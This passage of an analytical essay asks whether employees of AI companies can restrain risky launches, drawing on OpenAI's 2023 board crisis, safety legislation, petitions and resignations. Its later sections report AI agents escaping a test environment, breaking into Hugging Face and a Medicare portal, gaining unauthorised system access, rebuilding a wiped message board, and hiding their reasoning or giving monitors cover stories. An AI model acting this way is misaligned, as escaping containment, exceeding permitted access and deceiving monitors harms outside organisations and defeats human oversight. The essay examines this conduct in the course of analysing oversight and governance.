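None of this proves that money was why employees signed, because those who admired Altman would have signed without a share sale. Sutskever signed too, and he later testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, although his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. But if money persuaded even some of the staff, people who want to delay a profitable model will probably face resistance from their colleagues, since a delay also threatens the share price. The sums involved have grown since then. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company were all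 moving towards stock market listings that could be among the largest ever.

### Pressure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired five months after the letter, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not signed it "despite pressure to do so". According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, a company lawyer asked him before his dismissal whether he was loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing during the board events. Aschenbrenner thought the two most senior people who hadn't signed were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, who had both left by the time of the interview. Toner said in May 2024 that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared he would retaliate against them if they didn't support him. Mowshowitz noted that a large share of the non-signers were gone within six months, and inferred that many colleagues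 had probably signed to protect themselves.

Toner and Aschenbrenner both lost their positions at OpenAI, so neither is a neutral witness. The departures are also ambiguous, because people who disliked the company's direction had their own reasons to leave. Pressure explains the last signatures better than the first, because a missing name was unremarkable when 505 people had signed but stood out once 700 names out of 770 were public.

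If many employees signed out of fear, Altman had less support than the letter suggests. The same fear would keep some employees from signing a petition against management even if they agreed with it, so a secret ballot would better show what staff think about a dangerous launch.

### What the staff didn't know

The board's one-sentence explanation gave no example of anything Altman had concealed and, as Wolfe wrote, no further information had come out by Tuesday. The directors had evidence but felt unable to use it. According to Keach Hagey's book on Altman, which Reece (2025) quotes, this was because some of the most detailed evidence had come from Murati and the board thought it couldn't reveal that. The directors had counted on her to calm the employees, but she led the revolt instead.

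Sutskever also misjudged the staff. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his sworn testimony from October 2025 that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this was inconsistent with the mission. Toner, he said, answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She had a point, since a company whose mission is to benefit humanity could in principle serve it by closing. But the board had described no danger that would justify closing OpenAI, so employees had little reason to accept the loss of their company.

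If employees signed mainly because they didn't know the board's evidence, a future board or group of researchers could do much better by showing colleagues what it has. This is the most hopeful explanation for anyone who wants employees to act as a check. But it can't explain why Murati and Sutskever signed, since they knew the evidence better than almost anyone. Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed, yet he signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. He probably changed sides because he feared for the company. He testified that destroying it at that point would "definitely" not have served the mission.

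### Employees who thought the board was wrong

Some of the support for Altman was clearly sincere. Voss (2023), an engineer OpenAI recruited in 2019 to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote during the crisis that Altman and Brockman "have earned my trust, over and over and over again". Even people who refused to sign had lost faith in the directors. Aschenbrenner told Patel that by Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign, because it had lost too much credibility with employees. He objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board. It did ask for two independent directors, so he presumably wanted the rest to be independent too. Leike also said publicly that the board should resign.

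There was also a safety argument for signing. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, the board could no longer stop Altman and his colleagues from building the same models. It could influence only whether they built them under a nonprofit's control or at Microsoft, which had no such board. An employee who cared a great deal about restraint could reasonably have preferred nonprofit control.

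Others seem to have objected to the restraint itself. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Wolfe quotes, wrote that the week had taught him about "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions". More evidence from the directors might not have persuaded someone with that view.

If most signatories simply trusted Altman more than the board, the staff could still turn against a reckless chief executive, but only if they believed the danger was real and had already lost confidence in the executive.

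The letter doesn't show why each employee signed, and each of the four explanations was probably true of someone. The board's silence seems to best explain why so few employees defended it, while money and pressure help explain why almost everyone signed, rather than just a large majority.

### The employees behind the dismissal

The sceptic's account also leaves out how the crisis began, with senior employees supplying much of the case against Altman. Sutskever testified that the independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. He sent the memo as a disappearing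 email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

More of this material became public in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The New Yorker's reporters called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In May, Murati testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

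Part of the complaint did concern safety. Toner told an interviewer that Altman had sometimes been "outright lying to the board", according to Fortune (2024). She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by an internal safety board. But under questioning Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's word, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also admitted that he had not spoken to the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

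Within a week, information from a few employees led the board to remove Altman, and several hundred others used their bargaining power to get him reinstated. The information might have had more influence if someone had checked it first and the employees who supplied it had been willing to vouch for it to their colleagues.

### Did safety staff sign less often?

Safety staff may have been less keen on the letter than the rest of the company. While signatures were still coming in, readers checked the list for the ten people who wrote a 2023 OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. One had already left. Five of the other nine (56 per cent) had signed, compared with about 91 per cent of all staff at that stage.

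If each of the nine had decided independently and signed at the company-wide rate, the chance of four or more missing names would have been below 1 per cent. But they were colleagues who had probably discussed the letter, so their choices were not independent. Readers also picked out this paper because the missing names looked odd, and anyone who checks enough small teams will usually find an unusual one. At least 40 more employees signed after the count, possibly including some of the four. A missing signature also did not mean support for the board, as Aschenbrenner and Leike show. The count is therefore weak evidence, though it is a reason to look for better data on safety staff.

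### Staff with a stake in a launch

A safety dispute may never lead to an open letter if employees keep quiet about what they know. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect some employees to withhold or alter information when an outside reviewer asks whether their company is following its own safety policy. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or peers, want to protect their high pay, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Balafoutas and colleagues, which found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward.

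This is an inference from research outside AI, but it is plausible because the 2023 tender offer was a shared reward of this kind, and leaving something out of an interview takes much less effort than joining a revolt. The recommended countermeasures are anonymous surveys, private interviews and bonuses for compliance, though a bonus would have to be very large to compete with a tripling of the share price.

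OpenAI has also grown since the letter, from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 4,500 in 2026. Even if every signatory had stayed, they would make up only about a sixth of the staff. Altman said in a 2023 interview that he still approved every hire, and many of the signatories must have known him personally. That kind of loyalty, like near-unanimity of any kind, is harder to maintain among thousands of people. To match the share of staff who signed in 2023, a petition for or against Altman would now need more than 4,300 names. A future dispute will more likely involve a fraction of the staff, and a few dozen people who train or test the models could delay a launch more effectively than a thousand in sales.

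## Have employees changed what AI companies do?

Since mid-2024, current and former employees of AI companies have backed a safety bill that OpenAI opposed, fought the company's restructuring, signed petitions and resigned in public. The companies sometimes did what these employees wanted. It is hard to tell whether the employees were the reason, because regulators and voters often wanted the same thing, and serious incidents gave executives their own reasons to change course.

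### Support for a bill that Newsom vetoed

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and to publish their safety protocols. It would also have protected whistleblowers who went to the state's Attorney General. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, and stressed the company's support for federal regulation.

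William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both signed the Right to Warn letter, replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily committed to most of the bill's requirements, so the bill would mainly force it to keep its word. They also alleged that the company had violated its own safety procedures by deploying GPT-4 in India too early. They wrote that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, "the employees at the lab will be the first to know".

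On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed California's AI bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill. Three months earlier, only five current employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, four of them anonymously. Employees seem to have found it easier to disagree with their employer about legislation than to criticise its behaviour.

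Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He convened an expert group, and SB 53 enacted its recommendations a year later, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

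The employees lost in 2024, and OpenAI did not change its position. But SB 53 includes two things Saunders and Kokotajlo had praised in the earlier bill, published safety protocols and whistleblower protection. They deserve some credit for the second, because lawmakers had seen from the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements why it was needed. Most of the remaining credit belongs to Wiener and the expert group.

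### The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. Control would pass to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees who opposed the plan asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that OpenAI had used its charter as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. He told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. The judge refused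 the request because the brief made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions before her.

The second attempt went better. On 23 April 2025, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 2025). Both officials had power over the nonprofit's assets. The signatories asked them to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control (Not For Private Gain, *An Open Letter*, 2025).

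Twelve days later OpenAI announced that it would. OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general, and did not mention former staff. Similarly, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

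The final agreement of October 2025 gave the nonprofit the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Under the text signed with the California Attorney General (2025), a committee of the nonprofit can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

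In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaigners called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit lost its right to govern any artificial general intelligence OpenAI builds, and all but one of its directors also sat on the corporation's board. A director on both boards may find it hard to halt a profitable release.

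Of all the changes employees have campaigned for, this one matters most because it preserved a power to stop a model. But Delaware's attorney general had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the former employees intervened, and a coalition of California nonprofits and labour groups had also asked for action before the open letter. The former employees could only try to persuade the attorneys general, who had the power to go to court. Their testimony about what OpenAI had promised its staff probably strengthened the case, though the officials might well have reached the same result without it.

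### The Pentagon letters and "Pacing the Frontier"

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing the position of a competitor, Anthropic, in its contract dispute with the US military over how the military could use AI. The contract ended despite the letter.

Anthropic's own staff may have had more effect. In the Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) writes that researchers later complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Management had already resisted the Pentagon, so the researchers were at most holding it to a position it had taken. That is easier than getting a company to reverse a policy, as Google's staff did over Project Maven in 2018.

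The largest petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), launched on 28 July with 1,134 signatories and later had 1,171, all employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone can understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

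The statement's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they asked nothing of their employers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). An employee who signs the same text as the chief executive takes little risk, so the number of signatures is poor evidence that staff would oppose their companies.

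The petition may still have been useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each company can now see that its rivals' scientists share its worry, which should make an agreement easier to propose. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for coordinating without waiting for the government.

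The petition's effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before. On the day the petition appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). He connected this to the models that had broken out of their test environment.

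### OpenAI's politics

In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. By October 2026 it had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

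Employees have the bargaining power to change what AI companies do. Curi reports that competition for talent has raised pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep such people. A source close to the Trump administration, who had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

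An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Other sources told her that executives had adapted to safety incidents and a political backlash. Once some regulation looked inevitable, companies had an interest in shaping it. OpenAI's late support for the audit bill fits this explanation as well as it fits pressure from staff.

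There is better evidence that employees influenced a political donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Some researchers had openly criticised the fund. At the end of September 2026, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the employees for his decision.

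Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributes the decision to an intense backlash more generally. The public and the staff were probably angry for some of the same reasons, and an executive can ignore strangers more easily than the researchers he needs. It is also unclear whether the money stayed cancelled. A later article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, reports that the couple gave the fund $25 million, which could be either half of the pledge.

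Even if the staff deserve full credit, they changed only how an executive spent his own money. OpenAI also showed the limits of its tolerance by firing three safety researchers, within days of Brockman's announcement, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Resignations

Employees can resign alone and without permission. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in February 2026 several researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week and warned of the risks. More followed in the autumn.

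Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said the companies were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives" (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress-testing of alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than ten per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

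Within days, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei had already signed the July petition, so Coxon did not have to convince him.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in October. He argued that AI companies should be run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that a single mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that its models had become too capable for that approach. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

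The public learned from these resignations how insiders judged the danger, and the judgement was more credible because the insiders gave up good jobs over it. The resignations revealed few new facts. Robinson's main example, OpenAI's failure to contain its agents during testing, was already public. People who leave usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and they stop learning anything new about the company.

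Leaving also removes a dissenter from the company. Robinson can no longer object in a meeting before a launch, and whoever replaces him may worry less. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will tend to be more comfortable with the company's plans, and managers will hear fewer objections.

Whether this loss is worth it depends on what a dissenter wants to change. The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring relied on people who had left and could appeal to officials without risking their jobs. Brockman's staff could put pressure on him because they still worked there. Hubinger's example suggests that some employees can inform the public without resigning, at least at a company whose chief executive publicly shares their worry. In October 2026, OpenAI employees had more reason to doubt that they could do the same.

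### Fears about unreleased models

Some employees speak anonymously instead. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a "cover story". Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit first.

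This is the kind of warning the Right to Warn signatories had in mind, because it concerns models that outsiders cannot examine and came before their release. But anonymous sources are hard to check, and the article does not let readers judge how dangerous any particular model is. The sources may also be unrepresentative, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company credited the worried employees with these decisions.

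One proposal is to keep the best models inside the companies. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, that does not make a model safe, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping models internal would also leave the public more dependent on employees, because customers and independent researchers would never use the models.

### Who disclosed the agent incidents?

The incidents of 2026 test the claim by Saunders and Kokotajlo that employees will be the first to know. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face announced the breach, according to Koch, Turner and Scorah. They add that OpenAI kept at least one later incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. All three are advocates, but OpenAI could easily correct them if they had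 the order of events wrong.

In another case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI then became more open, and by mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

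| Incident | Who made it public first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, followed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of a German-language wiki | Outside investigators |
| OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents' activity on US government websites | Unclear, but the press reported it in September |
| Claude models' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search about 141,000 test transcripts |

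No employee is known to have disclosed any of these first, though a reporter may have had a source inside a company. One reason, in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, is that staff did not understand what they were seeing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. By then the agents had been communicating across tests that were supposed to be separate. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

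Two employees reportedly gave a more general warning months before the break-in, when they complained to executives about poor monitoring. The danger of poor monitoring was clear without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, and better monitoring might have caught the agents in May. But the two employees raised the problem only with executives, who could ignore it.

After an incident, the usual problem is that employees stay silent. If OpenAI kept a case quiet for weeks, some of its employees presumably knew about it and told nobody outside the company. Most may have assumed that OpenAI would disclose it, and an employee who went to the press would have had little legal protection.

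### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. In September 2026 Amodei promised them permanent access like that of employees, and Altman did the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

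Unlike an employee, an embedded evaluator has no promotion to lose at the company, can publish her findings under agreed rules, and has colleagues elsewhere who can check her judgement. She could also be the independent recipient that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. However, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Their access also depends on agreements with the companies they examine.

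Evaluators depend on employees too. Six people cannot follow every test at a company with thousands of staff, so they need employees to tell them which results look odd and which decisions managers rushed. Tomek Korbak was METR's contact at OpenAI, and an engineer who remembers his dismissal may answer an evaluator's questions but volunteer nothing. In May 2026, an evaluator could not have asked about the strange traffic unless somebody had mentioned it.
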